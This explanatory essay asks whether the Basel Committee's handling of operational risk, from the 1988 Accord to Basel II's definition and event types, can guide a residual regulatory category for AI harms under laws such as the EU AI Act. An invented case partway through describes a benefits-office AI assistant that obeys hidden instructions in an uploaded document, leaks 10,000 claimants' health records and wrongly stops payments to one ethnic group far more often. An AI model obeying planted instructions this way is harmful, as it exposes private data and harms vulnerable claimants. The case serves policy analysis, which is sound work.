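# Can Basel's residual definition of operational risk guide a catch-all category for AI harms?

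## What is a residual risk category, and why might AI regulation need one?

A residual category holds whatever the other categories in a scheme leave out, like the "other" box at the bottom of a form. Banks sort the ways they can lose money into named kinds, and for some years they treated operational risk (fraud, computer failure, clerical error and the like) as the remainder. Bank supervisors later gave it a definition of its own. Lawmakers now have a sorting problem with artificial intelligence, because one AI model can be part of many products and cause harms that fall under several bodies of law at once, or perhaps none. Whether the banks' experience offers them any guidance is an open question.

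A classification needs residual categories when it must cover every case but cannot list each one separately. For example, hospitals and statistical offices use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to code illnesses and causes of death. Many of its groups end with "other specified", for conditions that a doctor has identified but the list lacks, and "unspecified", for records with too little detail. The World Health Organization's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* explains that a statistical classification has a limited number of categories, which must not overlap and must together cover every condition. Conditions that are too rare or too poorly understood to have their own category therefore go into a residual one. The WHO leaves out "other" where the listed categories already cover every possibility, as when a condition must be either congenital or acquired.

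A drafter can define a class by the features a thing must have (a positive definition) or only by what a thing is not (a negative definition, or definition by exclusion). With a definition by exclusion, nobody has to foresee every case, but the class grows or shrinks whenever someone redraws the neighbouring classes. A positive definition avoids that instability but may leave out things its drafters never imagined.

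### Banks, capital and the risks that Basel names

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, disrupted international currency markets. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions and is based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. The Committee has no legal power over any bank. Brookings' *What is bank capital?* explains that its standards take effect only when member governments adopt them as rules.

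The best known of these standards concern capital, which the Bank of England's *What is capital?* describes as a cushion against unexpected losses. *Bank capital and liquidity*, by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that capital is a form of funding that can absorb losses, not a pile of cash in a vault. It is roughly the shareholders' stake, the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. A bank with assets worth 100 that owes 92 to its depositors and lenders has capital of 8. If it loses 5 on bad loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else. If it loses 10, it owes more than it owns. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, as Brookings points out, so banks want to have just enough of it to satisfy regulators, rating agencies and creditors. Every kind of risk that regulators add to the calculation therefore costs somebody money, and banks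 care a good deal about how regulators define each one.

Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, total capital must come to at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, meaning its assets after an adjustment for how risky they are. Three kinds of risk feed the total:

- Credit risk is the possibility that a borrower or trading partner will fail to pay what it has agreed to pay. That is the simplest definition in the BIS's *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk*.
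- Market risk, in the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk*, is the risk of losses from movements in market prices.
- Operational risk, as Brookings summarises it, is the risk that a bank will lose money because its procedures, staff or computer systems fail or fall short, or because of "external events".

In an example that the Basel Committee works through, a bank has 62 units of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, 2 for market risk and 12 for operational risk, or 76 in all. Eight per cent of 76 is about 6.1, and operational risk accounts for almost 1 of that. (A floor that limits the benefit of banks' own risk models then pushes this bank's requirement higher.)

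The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), which introduced the 8% capital ratio, dealt almost entirely with credit risk. The Committee added market risk in 1996 and operational risk later. All three now have definitions that state what they cover, but in 1998 many banks still defined operational risk as any risk that was neither market nor credit risk, according to the Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998).

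A definition that states what a category includes can still be broad. During the 2023 dispute over new American capital rules, Travis Hill, vice chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called operational risk "an amorphous concept, a catch-all category" that ranged from fraud to asteroids. He had voted against the proposal, according to Brookings, so he had reason to make the category sound unruly. Still, the phrase "external events" in Basel's definition has few natural limits.

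The Basel rules also still define the banking book by exclusion. Each bank has to divide its holdings between a trading book and a banking book. An instrument belongs in the trading book if the bank holds it for short-term resale, to profit from short-term price movements, to lock in arbitrage profits, or to hedge the risks of such positions. Under the Basel Committee's standard, everything else belongs in the banking book. The consequences of this division are clear because, broadly, banks must hold capital for market risk on the trading book and for credit risk on the banking book. The drafters also named some holdings, such as unlisted shares and loans to ordinary households, that a bank must always put in the banking book.

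### General-purpose models and the classes of AI law

The term "general-purpose AI" entered regulation with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The Act defines it positively, by the features a model must have. The model must be trained on a large amount of data, show significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be something other firms can build into a variety of products. The models behind the well-known chatbots are examples. One company trains such a model, others build a tutor, a coding tool or a customer helpline on top of it, and schools, firms and public offices use those products.

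The law mostly meets these products through regulatory classes. A regulatory class is a category of harm, product or use to which a law attaches duties and an enforcer. "Personal data breach" is one and "medical device" is another. The AI Act adds classes of its own, and Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sets out the four tiers. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring by governments. It permits high-risk uses under strict conditions; these include sifting job applications, scoring credit and deciding who is eligible for welfare. For a limited-risk system such as a chatbot, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. (Separate provisions cover general-purpose models, including those that carry what the Act calls systemic risk.)

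The bottom tier, minimal risk, is a residual category. It covers every AI system that the higher tiers leave out, from spam filters to video games, and Teichmann reckons that this is the vast majority of them. Their makers have no mandatory duties under the Act, though other laws still apply. The banking book is also defined by exclusion, but banks must hold capital against the assets in it. A residual definition therefore settles only what belongs to a category, and the requirements for its members are a separate decision.

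Schwab and colleagues supply part of an argument for a different kind of residual category in AI law, one that carries duties. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Because the model serves many purposes, nobody can see all those capabilities by looking at a single product, yet most authorities look at products and uses. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, four in five of the bodies that govern AI have mandates older than general-purpose models, and incident reports go through channels designed for other purposes. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from, and an old mandate can still fit. For example, a privacy regulator from the 1990s can investigate a leak whatever software caused it. The case for a new category depends on finding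 harms that the old mandates miss.

### Residual risk is something else

In AI law, the phrase "residual risk" has a different meaning, the risk left after safeguards are applied. Teichmann explains that Article 9(5) of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, and that a provider who cannot do so even with state-of-the-art measures should not deploy the system. Bankers use the phrase in the same way. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) reports that some banks have argued that capital should cover only the residual risks left after insurance.

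A residual risk is an amount of danger, and it can exist within a class that the law names precisely. If a hospital has thoroughly tested an AI system that reads scans, the chance that it still misses a tumour is residual risk, and the system may clearly belong to the class of medical devices. A residual category is a set of things that nobody has named, and the danger in it may be large or trivial. A "residual risk category" is therefore a leftover class of risks.

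### Three jobs for a category

A category in a set of rules can do three jobs. It can draw attention to certain events and prompt people to report them, so that someone counts them and notices when they become more common. It can make a particular person or office responsible for dealing with them. And it can trigger a duty or a charge, such as a safety test, a fine or a minimum amount of capital.

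Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, describes all three at work in banking. He calls definitions "attention-directing devices" because they determine what managers and regulators look at. They also determine whom it makes sense to blame. If operational risk means system failures and payment errors, the technical staff who run the systems can answer for it. If it includes unauthorised trading of the kind that ruined Barings, a British bank, in 1995, then senior management has to answer, because the failure was one of oversight. For banks, the charge is the capital requirement.

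Attaching a capital charge to a category can distort the count of events that the category was meant to support. Once an event raises a department's charge, the department has a reason not to report it. Power observes that operational departments may hide such events or pass them off as credit or market losses. In-house lawyers and personnel specialists have no reason to hide events, since every near miss they report makes their own work look more important. Other managers may exaggerate losses to win a bigger budget.

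A residual category may do one job well and others hardly at all. The "other specified" codes in medicine let statisticians count every patient but don't make anyone responsible for anything. The banking book reliably triggers a capital requirement, but a manager learns very little about an asset just from knowing that it is in the banking book. Whether a definition by exclusion is good enough depends on which of these jobs the category has to do.

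### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI assistant that a software company built on another firm's general-purpose model. The assistant reads the documents that claimants upload, looks up their files and can stop or continue their payments. Somebody uploads a document with a hidden instruction, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to release claimants' records. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. The assistant follows the hidden instruction and exposes the health records of 10,000 claimants.

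The assistant also wrongly stops payments to 9% of claimants from one ethnic group, compared with 3% of other claimants. Twelve people who lost their payments could not buy medicine and are now in hospital.

A data protection officer would see this as a breach of confidential records. A security engineer would see an attack through an uploaded file, and a discrimination lawyer would see an error rate three times as high for one group as for the others. Hospital staff see twelve emergency admissions and may never learn that software was involved. If the office is in the EU, the assistant probably also falls into the AI Act's high-risk class because it plays a part in welfare decisions. The event is a cross-cutting harm, meaning that its effects fall under several regulatory classes.

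Each of the three jobs looks difficult here. Reports might go to four authorities, and possibly none of them would learn that fifty other offices use the same model. Responsibility could lie with the firm that trained the model, the company that built the assistant or the office that let it stop payments without review. The charge is also uncertain, because separate penalties for the leak and the discrimination might cover the whole harm or might leave out how a stopped payment put someone in hospital.

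The case leaves open whether privacy, security, discrimination and safety law together cover the whole event or leave some part that nobody has to notice, answer for or pay for. If they do leave a gap, lawmakers could create a residual category for whatever the named categories leave out, or they could try to define this kind of event by its own features.

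## Did Basel ever define operational risk as everything that is not credit or market risk?

The Basel Committee's 1988 agreement on bank capital (the 1988 Accord, or Basel I) does not define operational risk or use the term. The definition of operational risk as any risk that is neither credit risk nor market risk belonged to banks, and the Committee recorded it in 1998 as something banks had told its staff. Basel II later adopted a positive definition. On a popular account, this replaced a negative definition in the 1988 Accord. If that were true, bank supervisors would have run a catch-all category for more than a decade before giving it up, and lawmakers could study how it performed.

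### What the 1988 Accord covers

The Basel Committee published the Accord in July 1988 to make international banks sounder and to reduce the advantage of banks in countries where supervisors required less capital. The Accord gave each kind of asset one of five weights, from 0% for cash to 100% for a loan to a private company, and banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital of at least 8% of their weighted assets. A bank that lent 1,000 to private companies therefore needed capital of 80. Loans fully secured on the borrower's home had a weight of 50% because very few of them went bad in most countries, so 1,000 of home loans needed only 40.

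These weights measure the danger that borrowers will not pay. The Committee dealt with other risks mainly in two short passages. In paragraph 8 it wrote that supervisors also needed to take account of "other risks, notably interest rate risk and the investment risk on securities". In paragraph 31 it gave more examples, including exchange rate risk and concentration risk (the danger of lending too much to one borrower or industry). National supervisors could add some of these to the calculation, and some countries intended to keep a charge for open positions in foreign currencies. The Committee had not tried to standardise any of this.

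Everything on those lists is a financial risk. The bank loses money because a price or an interest rate moves, or because it has put too much money in one place. The lists don't include clerical mistakes, fraud by traders or computer failures. The closest the Accord comes to a bank's own operations is a 100% weight for premises, plant and equipment, which covers them as assets on the balance sheet but doesn't cover operational failures.

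The dates are also a problem for the popular account. Defining operational risk as neither credit nor market risk makes sense only once market risk is a separate class, and the capital rules did not treat it as one until 1996. In 1988 "other risks" meant risks other than credit risk, including exchange rate risk, which supervisors now treat as market risk.

Paragraph 31 made operational risk at most one unnamed part of the remainder. Its list of examples is open-ended, so the other risks could have included fraud and computer failure. But the popular account says that operational risk was the whole remainder. To define it that way, the Committee would have had to count a loss on foreign currency as operational, and nobody proposed that.

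The Accord does contain a residual category in its list of risk weights, where the entries at 100% end with "all other assets". Since 100% was the highest weight, a bank could not lower its capital requirement by holding an asset the drafters had not foreseen. The Accord had no similar category for kinds of risk.

### The cushion that made a definition unnecessary

Banks suffered frauds and computer failures after 1988 as they had before, and they still needed capital to absorb the losses. The Committee's explanation, in paragraph 2 of the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2001), a consultative paper from January of that year, is that the capital required for credit risk implicitly covered other risks too. The requirement was crude and generous enough to leave a cushion for risks that nobody had measured. The Basel Committee's *A New Capital Adequacy Framework* (2000) contains an earlier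 version of the same explanation, with a reference to "an acknowledged buffer to cover unquantified risks". (The Committee issued that paper in June 1999. The later year is the date of a copy on the website of India's central bank.)

Banks and supervisors needed no definition of operational risk under the 1988 rules because no duty or charge depended on whether a loss was operational. A bank calculated its required capital from its loans and other assets, and that cushion absorbed losses whether the cause was a bankrupt borrower or a dishonest cashier.

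The arrangement effectively assumed that other risks were proportional to credit risk, a weakness the Basel Committee acknowledged in 1999. Suppose the bank above stops lending to companies and lends the same 1,000 to homebuyers. Its required capital falls from 80 to 40, leaving less to absorb losses from a computer failure, although it has the same computers and probably more paperwork. A bank that mostly processed payments for other firms would have few loans and hardly any required capital. Yet in interviews the Committee published in 1998, banks named payment processing as one of the activities where operational risk could do the most damage.

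The cushion did one of the three jobs that a category can do. It made banks hold some capital against these losses, but it did not count the losses or put anyone in charge of them.

There is some reason to doubt the Committee's account, which it gave after the fact. The 1988 text does not mention a cushion for unmeasured risks or explain how the Committee arrived at 8%. By 1999 the Committee also had a use for the idea of a cushion, because it was proposing a separate charge for risks that the old rules had covered only unintentionally or because their charges were generous. In *Operational Risk*, Goodhart (2001), an economist at the London School of Economics, described the new emphasis on operational risk as partly "just a smoke-screen". He argued that the Committee was offering lower capital requirements to banks that adopted better methods of measuring credit and market risk. If many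 banks accepted, average capital would fall, which the authorities did not want, so they needed something to add back. The Committee's stated aim in 1999, to keep at least the current overall level of capital in the system, fits that reading.

This criticism is of the Committee's motives, and if anything it supports the existence of the cushion, because the authorities could only want to replace capital that had been there. Bankers agreed that it had been there. Shirreff's *Risk management* reports that Mark Laycock, then head of operational risk at Deutsche Bank, reminded delegates in November 1999 that the 1988 rules had a cushion built in. Laycock also wondered whether the rule that made banks multiply their own estimates of market risk by at least three was really a charge for operational risk. Bankers had a clear motive to say this, since a new charge on top of an existing cushion would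 make banks pay twice. Supervisors wanted the new charge and bankers did not, yet both said the old rules contained a cushion. Their agreement makes it believable that the rules worked this way, though it leaves open what the drafters intended in 1988.

### Where the negative definition came from

In September 1998, when it had only just begun to work on operational risk, the Basel Committee published the results of interviews with about thirty major banks. It found no agreed definition. Many banks defined operational risk as any risk other than credit or market risk, and some defined it as the risk of loss from human or technical error. "Many" and "some" are the Committee's words, and it gave no numbers.

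The popular account probably comes from a Basel document that reports the negative definition as something banks told interviewers, although how the account developed from there is a guess. The Committee opened the same document by describing operational risk by what it includes. It wrote that the most important types involve breakdowns in internal controls and corporate governance, which can lead to losses through error, fraud or a failure to act in time. It also listed major failures of information technology, and fires and other disasters. These examples are too loose to serve as a legal definition, but they do not define operational risk by exclusion.

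The banks interviewed also did not agree much on what the remainder contained. Most counted technology risk as operational risk, but some treated it as a separate class. A bank that set technology apart and defined operational risk as whatever was left would report less operational risk than its rivals, even if its computers failed just as often. The banks also disagreed about settlement. If a bank's back office fails to complete a trade on time, the mistake is clerical, but the bank may be left with a debt that the other side never pays or with shares that have fallen in price. Some banks did not think such events necessarily belonged under operational risk.

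The British Bankers' Association and two other trade associations, one of them for the derivatives industry, carried out a second survey with the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers on how financial firms handled operational risk. Shirreff reported that 48% of the firms, a large minority, used a negative definition. By the time the associations presented the study on 9 November 1999, they had agreed on a positive definition, which the Basel Committee adopted in 2001 with small changes.

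One of the sponsors recalled that 15 banks needed four hours just to agree on categories of loss. The group also spent a long time discussing general business risk, such as the damage that a change in European competition law might do to a bank's profits, before leaving it out. A definition by exclusion would have made that discussion unnecessary. A change in competition law is neither a credit risk nor a market risk, so it would have counted as operational risk automatically, whether or not anyone thought it belonged with fraud and computer failure.

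Writers of the period also treated the negative definition as one of several. Goodhart found almost as many definitions as papers on the subject, and listed this one as an example. GlobalCapital's *Operational Risk Measurement and Pricing*, a short primer for the derivatives trade, attributes it to "some institutions".

### Two proposals to charge for the remainder

The Committee came closest to the residual definition on 3 June 1999, when it announced that it wanted to replace the 1988 Accord. Its press release, *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999), proposed an explicit charge for "other risks, principally operational risk", because these risks had become too important to leave without separate treatment.

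In the full paper, the Basel Committee sorted banking risks into credit risk, market risk and other risks. The last group was a residual category, and this time the Committee meant to attach a charge to it. But operational risk was only one part of that group, alongside liquidity risk (the danger that a bank cannot find the cash to pay what it owes on time), legal risk, reputational risk, and the interest rate risk on loans and other holdings in the banking book. The Committee left operational risk undefined. It was considering several bases for the charge, including a bank's revenues, costs or total assets.

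Even so, some readers at the time saw a negative definition here. Shirreff wrote that the Committee called operational risk "other risks" once market and credit risk were removed, and put the Committee alongside the 48% of firms. This is the best evidence for the popular account, since it comes from a journalist who was following the negotiations. His description is understandable as shorthand, because operational risk was the part of the remainder that worried bankers most. But it does not match the paper's own list, and in January 2001 the Basel Committee described operational risk as "a subset of other risks". *Operational risk and regulatory capital*, published in the Financial Instruments Tax and Accounting Review in 2000, was more accurate in saying that the June paper "clearly kept its options open" about what the term meant.

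The European Commission was less cautious in its own consultation paper on bank capital, published in late November 1999. According to the third part of GlobalCapital's *The EU on Capital Adequacy*, the Commission defined other risks as those that were not credit, market or interest rate risks. These included, but were not limited to, operational, legal and reputational risk. The Commission did not define operational risk itself, explaining that no harmonised definition existed.

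GlobalCapital reported that market participants were disappointed. They had some reason to be, because the Basel Committee's standards were for large international banks, while the Commission's rules would cover a much wider range of firms and, as GlobalCapital pointed out in the first part of the series, would be binding once European legislators adopted them. The Commission also wanted to check whether each bank's systems distinguished other risks from credit and market risks, so banks would have had to define in detail a distinction that the Commission had only outlined.

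The Commission did list some features that these risks shared. They cut across business lines, banks had only primitive techniques for measuring them and managed them only in part, and the prices of banking products generally did not reflect them. Most of these features describe how little banks knew about the risks, so they fall short of a positive definition. If a bank learned to measure and price the risk of card fraud, card fraud would lose most of these features even if it remained just as common.

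The two papers also defined "other risks" differently. Basel's June paper included interest rate risk in the banking book, and the Commission's November paper excluded it, although banks' exposure to interest rates had not changed. The "other risks" in the two proposals are therefore not directly comparable.

The Commission could propose a charge on such a vaguely defined class because it planned to base the charge on a bank's size and income, so nobody would have to decide which losses were "other". The 1988 cushion had worked in much the same way, using loans as the measure. The industry objected that such a formula would not reflect a bank's real exposure and would favour small institutions. The Commission replied, in effect, that the alternatives were worse for now, because models of these risks were at an early stage and banks would apply them inconsistently. The charge was a reasonable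 way to raise capital, but it gave banks little reason to be more careful, since a bank that halved its frauds would face the same charge.

### Who held the definition, and what they used it for

Banks held the negative definition and used it for their own management. In 1998 it served mainly to draw attention to operational risk. Most of the banks that the Basel Committee interviewed had only recently become aware of operational risk as a separate category. Few measured it regularly, and only about half had a manager formally responsible for measuring and monitoring it. Banks hardly needed a definition to decide who should answer for a loss, since nearly all of them gave primary responsibility to the head of the business where the problem arose, and many charged the loss to that business.

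The lack of an agreed definition may have mattered more for firms that had begun to set aside capital voluntarily. The 1999 survey charted the share of capital that 16 firms allocated to operational and business risks. According to Shirreff, the shares ranged from 10% to 65%, with a cluster around 20%. Some of that spread is probably real, because firms in different lines of business run different risks. But each share also depends on how much the firm had already put under other headings, and the chart can't show how much of the spread comes from each cause.

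The Basel Committee used "other risks" as a heading but never defined operational risk by exclusion. Among the authorities, the European Commission came closest to attaching a legal charge to a class defined that way, in a consultation paper and for "other risks" as a whole. Basel is therefore a weaker precedent for lawmakers than the popular account suggests. Under the 1988 Accord, supervisors relied on spare capital and there was no official category of operational risk, so there are no earlier results to compare with those of the definition that followed.

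## How and why did the Basel Committee replace "other risks" with a named definition?

The Basel Committee took five years to turn "other risks" into a defined term. In June 1999 it proposed a capital charge for risks outside credit and market risk. In January 2001 it narrowed the charge to operational risk and defined the term. That September a group of its supervisors trimmed the definition to the version Basel II adopted in 2004. Under the rules, supervisors still review the excluded risks bank by bank.

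### From a trade definition to paragraph 644

Power notes that the Committee took its wording from the definition that the British Bankers' Association and its partners had agreed on in 1999. Supervisors surveyed banks again in the summer of 2000, and the Committee reported in its January 2001 paper that a large number now used the associations' definition or something close to it. It gave no percentage, so it is unclear how far the share of firms with a negative definition had fallen from 48% in 1999. Banks also knew by then that a charge was coming, which may have led them to agree sooner.

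In January 2001 the Committee defined operational risk as the risk of direct or indirect loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events. The definition covers losses that occur because a bank lets one clerk approve large payments alone, a dealer hides losing trades, a computer crashes, or a flood hits.

The words "direct or indirect" stayed in the definition for eight months. The Committee wanted capital to cover some indirect losses but admitted it could not yet say which. It planned to count the cost of fixing a problem, payments to outsiders and write-downs (reductions in the recorded value of an asset). It was undecided about near misses. Banks disagreed over whether to count indirect losses to reflect damage to their reputations.

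In May 2001 the Committee got around this problem by listing the costs that banks should count when they reported their past losses. The list appeared in the instructions for its survey, the Basel Committee's *QIS 2* (2001), short for "quantitative impact study". If a computer fault stops trading and the price of something the bank holds moves against it in the meantime, the bank counts the loss on closing the position, any payments to clients, the fee of a consultant hired for the problem and staff overtime. It does not count new hardware or the income it missed.

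The list of costs made the adjectives "direct or indirect" unnecessary, and the Basel Committee's Risk Management Group dropped them in its *Working Paper on the Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (September 2001). The group said that people had worried about what the phrase meant, and explained that the capital charge would not cover all indirect losses or missed opportunities. Read alone, the shorter definition is broader because "loss" is now unqualified, but the list of costs limits it.

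The Basel Committee released the working paper with a notice that its authors' views were not necessarily official. The Committee then made the wording official in paragraph 644 of Basel II, which the BIS published in June 2004. The same definition is still in force in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets).

### What the Committee put in and what it left out

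Paragraph 644 also settles three borderline cases: it includes legal risk and excludes strategic and reputational risk.

In June 1999 the Committee listed legal risk and operational risk separately under "other risks". In January 2001 it added legal risk to the definition of operational risk in a one-line footnote, without explaining why. The 2004 text adds that legal risk includes exposure to fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements, which suggests a reason. When a bank's staff mislead customers, the bank usually pays for the failure through a fine or a settlement, so a definition that excluded legal risk would have missed most of the cost of failures it was meant to cover.

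Strategic risk is the danger that a bank chooses the wrong business or runs it on the wrong plan. Reputational risk is the danger that customers and lenders stop trusting it. The Committee said it left both out because parts of "other risks" remained very difficult to measure. Banks also opposed including them. In the 2000 survey, almost all banks rejected a regulatory charge for strategic and business risk, although many already chose to set aside capital for it. They could evidently make some estimate of the risk, so measurement problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A bank may accept its own rough estimate but object when a supervisor turns it into a requirement.

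In the May 2001 survey, the Committee gave banks a flowchart for applying the exclusion. Banks left out any loss that arose from "a tactical or strategic business decision". For example, the loss from opening forty branches in the wrong towns is strategic, but the loss from a fire at one of them is operational.

The Risk Management Group confirmed in September 2001 that the definition also left out systemic risk, which in banking means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The exclusion fits the way the Committee meant to measure the charge, because a bank's records show its own losses but not those it would cause at other banks.

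### Why the charge needed a name

The Committee wanted a separate charge mainly because it planned to measure credit risk more finely, which would shrink the old capital cushion. It also argued that operational risk was growing because banks relied on fast-changing technology, handed more work to outside firms and merged, which tested newly joined computer systems. Some financing techniques lowered a bank's credit risk, so the capital tied to its lending could fall even though the same techniques raised its operational risk.

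These reasons support a charge but don't explain why it needed a definition. The European Commission had planned to charge banks for a loosely described remainder, based on their size and income. The Committee, by contrast, hoped that charges would eventually reflect each bank's own losses, but most banks had hardly begun to record them. Large operational losses are also rare, so a bank that has never employed a rogue trader cannot use its own records to estimate what one would cost.

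The Committee therefore urged banks to pool their loss data in shared databases with consistent definitions. Banks that agree on what fraud is can pool their fraud records, but they can't usefully pool their losses from "other risks", because one bank may include computer failures in that category and another may not.

Power saw a contradiction in this plan, because the advanced methods were supposed to reflect the individual bank, yet pooled figures come largely from other banks. He also pointed out that banks treat their losses as confidential. His objection is a good reason to doubt the precision of the resulting charge, but it does not weaken the case for a common definition, since even a bank that uses only its own records needs a stable rule for what to include.

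### Causes, events and effects

The definition sorts operational risk by cause: processes, people, systems and external events. The Committee thought this was right for managers, who want to know why something went wrong, but it conceded in January 2001 that banks had barely begun to measure causes. It therefore listed six effects, meaning the ways a loss appears in a bank's accounts, such as write-downs, legal costs and compensation to clients. By May it had added seven event types and made them the main classification. The list of effects became a worksheet that banks did not have to submit.

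Events are easier to count than causes. Suppose a tired clerk, working with a confusing screen, sends 50,000 to the wrong account. Nobody checks the payment, and the recipient spends the money and cannot repay it. Two investigators could reasonably disagree about whether the cause was the clerk, the screen or the missing check, but they would agree that the event was a data entry error and the effect was a loss of 50,000. Sorting by event lets banks combine their records without first agreeing on causes.

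The event types appear in full in an annex to Basel II, here as it stands in the BIS edition of 2006.

| Event type | What it covers | Some of the annex's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | Unreported trades, embezzlement, bribes |
| External fraud | Fraud or theft by outsiders | Robbery, forgery, hacking |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law; personal injury claims; discrimination | Disputes over pay or dismissal, accidents |
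| Clients, products and business practices | Careless or unintended failures in duties to clients; faulty products | Breach of privacy, model errors, aggressive sales |
| Damage to physical assets | Damage from natural disasters and other events | Storms, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interruptions to the bank's work | Failures of hardware, software or power supply |
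| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions; trouble with trading partners and suppliers | Data entry errors, missing legal documents |

The last type, execution, delivery and process management, also serves as a residual category within the Committee's positive scheme. A bank that followed the May 2001 flowchart checked a loss for fraud, then for breaches of employment or safety law, damage to physical assets, system failure and failure in a duty to clients. Any loss that matched none of these went into the last type. This residual category is narrow because a loss reaches it only after the bank has ruled out a strategic decision and confirmed a financial effect.

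### Where privacy, hacking, discrimination and physical damage go

The harms in the invented benefits office case fit this scheme. Breach of privacy comes under clients, products and business practices, and hacking and theft of information come under external fraud. A leak could fit both categories, but the flowchart settles most such cases because a bank checks for fraud before it considers its duties to clients.

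The annex lists "all discrimination types" under employment practices and workplace safety. That presumably includes refusing a customer a loan because of her ethnicity, although the heading suggests disputes with staff. The annex divides physical harm between this event type, which covers personal injury claims, and a separate one for damage to a bank's buildings.

Such different harms fit into one list because the Committee counts each one as money the bank loses. All seven definitions in the annex begin with the word "losses", and theft of information counts only if it causes a monetary loss. A bank can therefore add up what a leak and an act of discrimination each cost it without deciding which is worse.

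If the benefits office were a bank, it might pay 3 million in settlements over the leaked health records and 1 million to claimants whose payments it wrongly stopped. It would record 4 million in operational losses. Under the current standard, a bank must treat all losses with a common root cause as one event. The Committee gives the example of a security breach that leads to fraud against many customers. The leak would therefore be one event, however many of the 10,000 people claimed. The stopped payments would probably be a separate event, since the hidden instruction did not cause them.

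The twelve people in hospital would appear in the records only through what the bank paid them. If they never learned that software was involved and made no claim, the bank would record nothing for them. The bank could also omit events with losses below a minimum, currently €20,000, which national supervisors may raise to €100,000 for larger banks. The scheme can classify every kind of harm in the case because it leaves out any part of the harm that costs the bank nothing.

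### A bad loan with forged papers

Positive definitions can overlap, so the Committee had to decide how to treat boundary losses, which have an operational cause and a credit or market effect. Suppose a bank lends a company 1 million, secured by a warehouse worth 600,000, and the company fails with nothing left. If the ownership documents were valid, the bank would sell the warehouse and lose 400,000. But the company forged them, so the bank loses the whole million. The extra 600,000 is due to forgery, which the annex lists as external fraud, but it is also part of the loss on a bad loan.

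In May 2001 the Committee asked banks to report all operational losses, even those they might already have counted as credit losses, and to estimate the overlap so that it could find out how much double counting there was. The bank would have reported the 600,000 as external fraud. The Committee was less sure about errors in loan documents and failures to make a bank's claim on security legally enforceable, which it marked as "subject to discussion".

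In September 2001, the working group proposed that a bank should record the 600,000 in its database of operational losses but treat it as a credit loss when calculating capital, so that the bank would not hold capital twice for the same loss. Basel II kept that rule in 2004 for credit losses of a kind that banks had traditionally kept in their credit records, such as losses from failures in managing collateral. Banks had to flag these losses separately in their operational databases if they were large enough to matter.

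For losses related to market risk, the Committee reversed the working group's rule. In the earlier example of a computer fault that stops trading while a price moves against the bank, the loss counted as market risk for capital purposes under the September 2001 proposal and as operational risk under the 2004 text. A likely reason is that banks calculate market risk from how far prices might move against their positions, which does not account for mistakes or fraud. Credit records, by contrast, already included losses made worse by bad paperwork, because a bank that wrote off a loan usually wrote off the whole of it.

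The definition of operational risk was the same in both texts, so it cannot have determined the outcome in either case. The loss from the forged papers meets the definition but carries no operational risk charge. The Committee has since closed a possible gap by requiring banks to leave a credit-related loss out of their operational data only if they have already accounted for it in their credit calculation.

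### The remainder that survived

Basel II has three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital that a bank calculates by rule, Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of the individual bank, and Pillar 3 is public disclosure. After consulting on its 1999 proposal, the Committee decided to set a Pillar 1 capital charge for only one of the "other risks", operational risk. It left the rest, including liquidity risk and the interest rate risk on loans, to Pillars 2 and 3.

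Basel II keeps the old heading "Other risks" for paragraph 742, in its part on supervisory review. There the Committee acknowledges that reputational and strategic risk are hard to measure and says it expects banks to get better at managing them. Some paragraphs earlier, it tells banks to consider all their material risks when they assess how much capital they need, and warns that the risks it goes on to name are not a complete list.

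Under Pillar 2, a bank must assess even unnamed risks for which no formula sets a capital requirement, and its supervisor must evaluate the assessment. According to the Committee's January 2001 list of responses for operational risk, a dissatisfied supervisor can monitor the bank more closely, demand better controls, require more capital or insist on changes in senior management. This arrangement avoids the need to define every risk in advance, but two supervisors may judge similar banks differently, and a bank cannot work out beforehand what an unnamed risk will cost it.

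### Who would answer, and who would pay

Michael Power argued that the definition allocated responsibility and expertise as much as it described a risk. He thought the question of what operational risk is could not be separated from the question "Who is reinventing themselves in the name of operational ..." While operational risk was a residual category, it and the people who dealt with it had low status. Once it was a named part of the capital rules, internal auditors gained influence they could not have imagined in the 1980s, lawyers could present their advice as the management of legal risk, and banks created a new job, the operational risk manager.

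Power's point about blame, which draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, also helps explain the exclusions. The definition leaves out matters such as bad marketing, poor public relations and changes in tax law, for which nobody would hold a head of information security responsible. These belong to senior management, whose strategic choices the capital charge does not cover.

He also doubted the usual story that the collapse of Barings created the category. He wrote that the Committee was already rethinking its 1988 rules, and that the new category allowed people to retell Barings as a case of operational risk. For evidence of timing, he looked at the annual reports of ten large banks, which he called a non-systematic sample, and found that only two mentioned operational risk before 1998.

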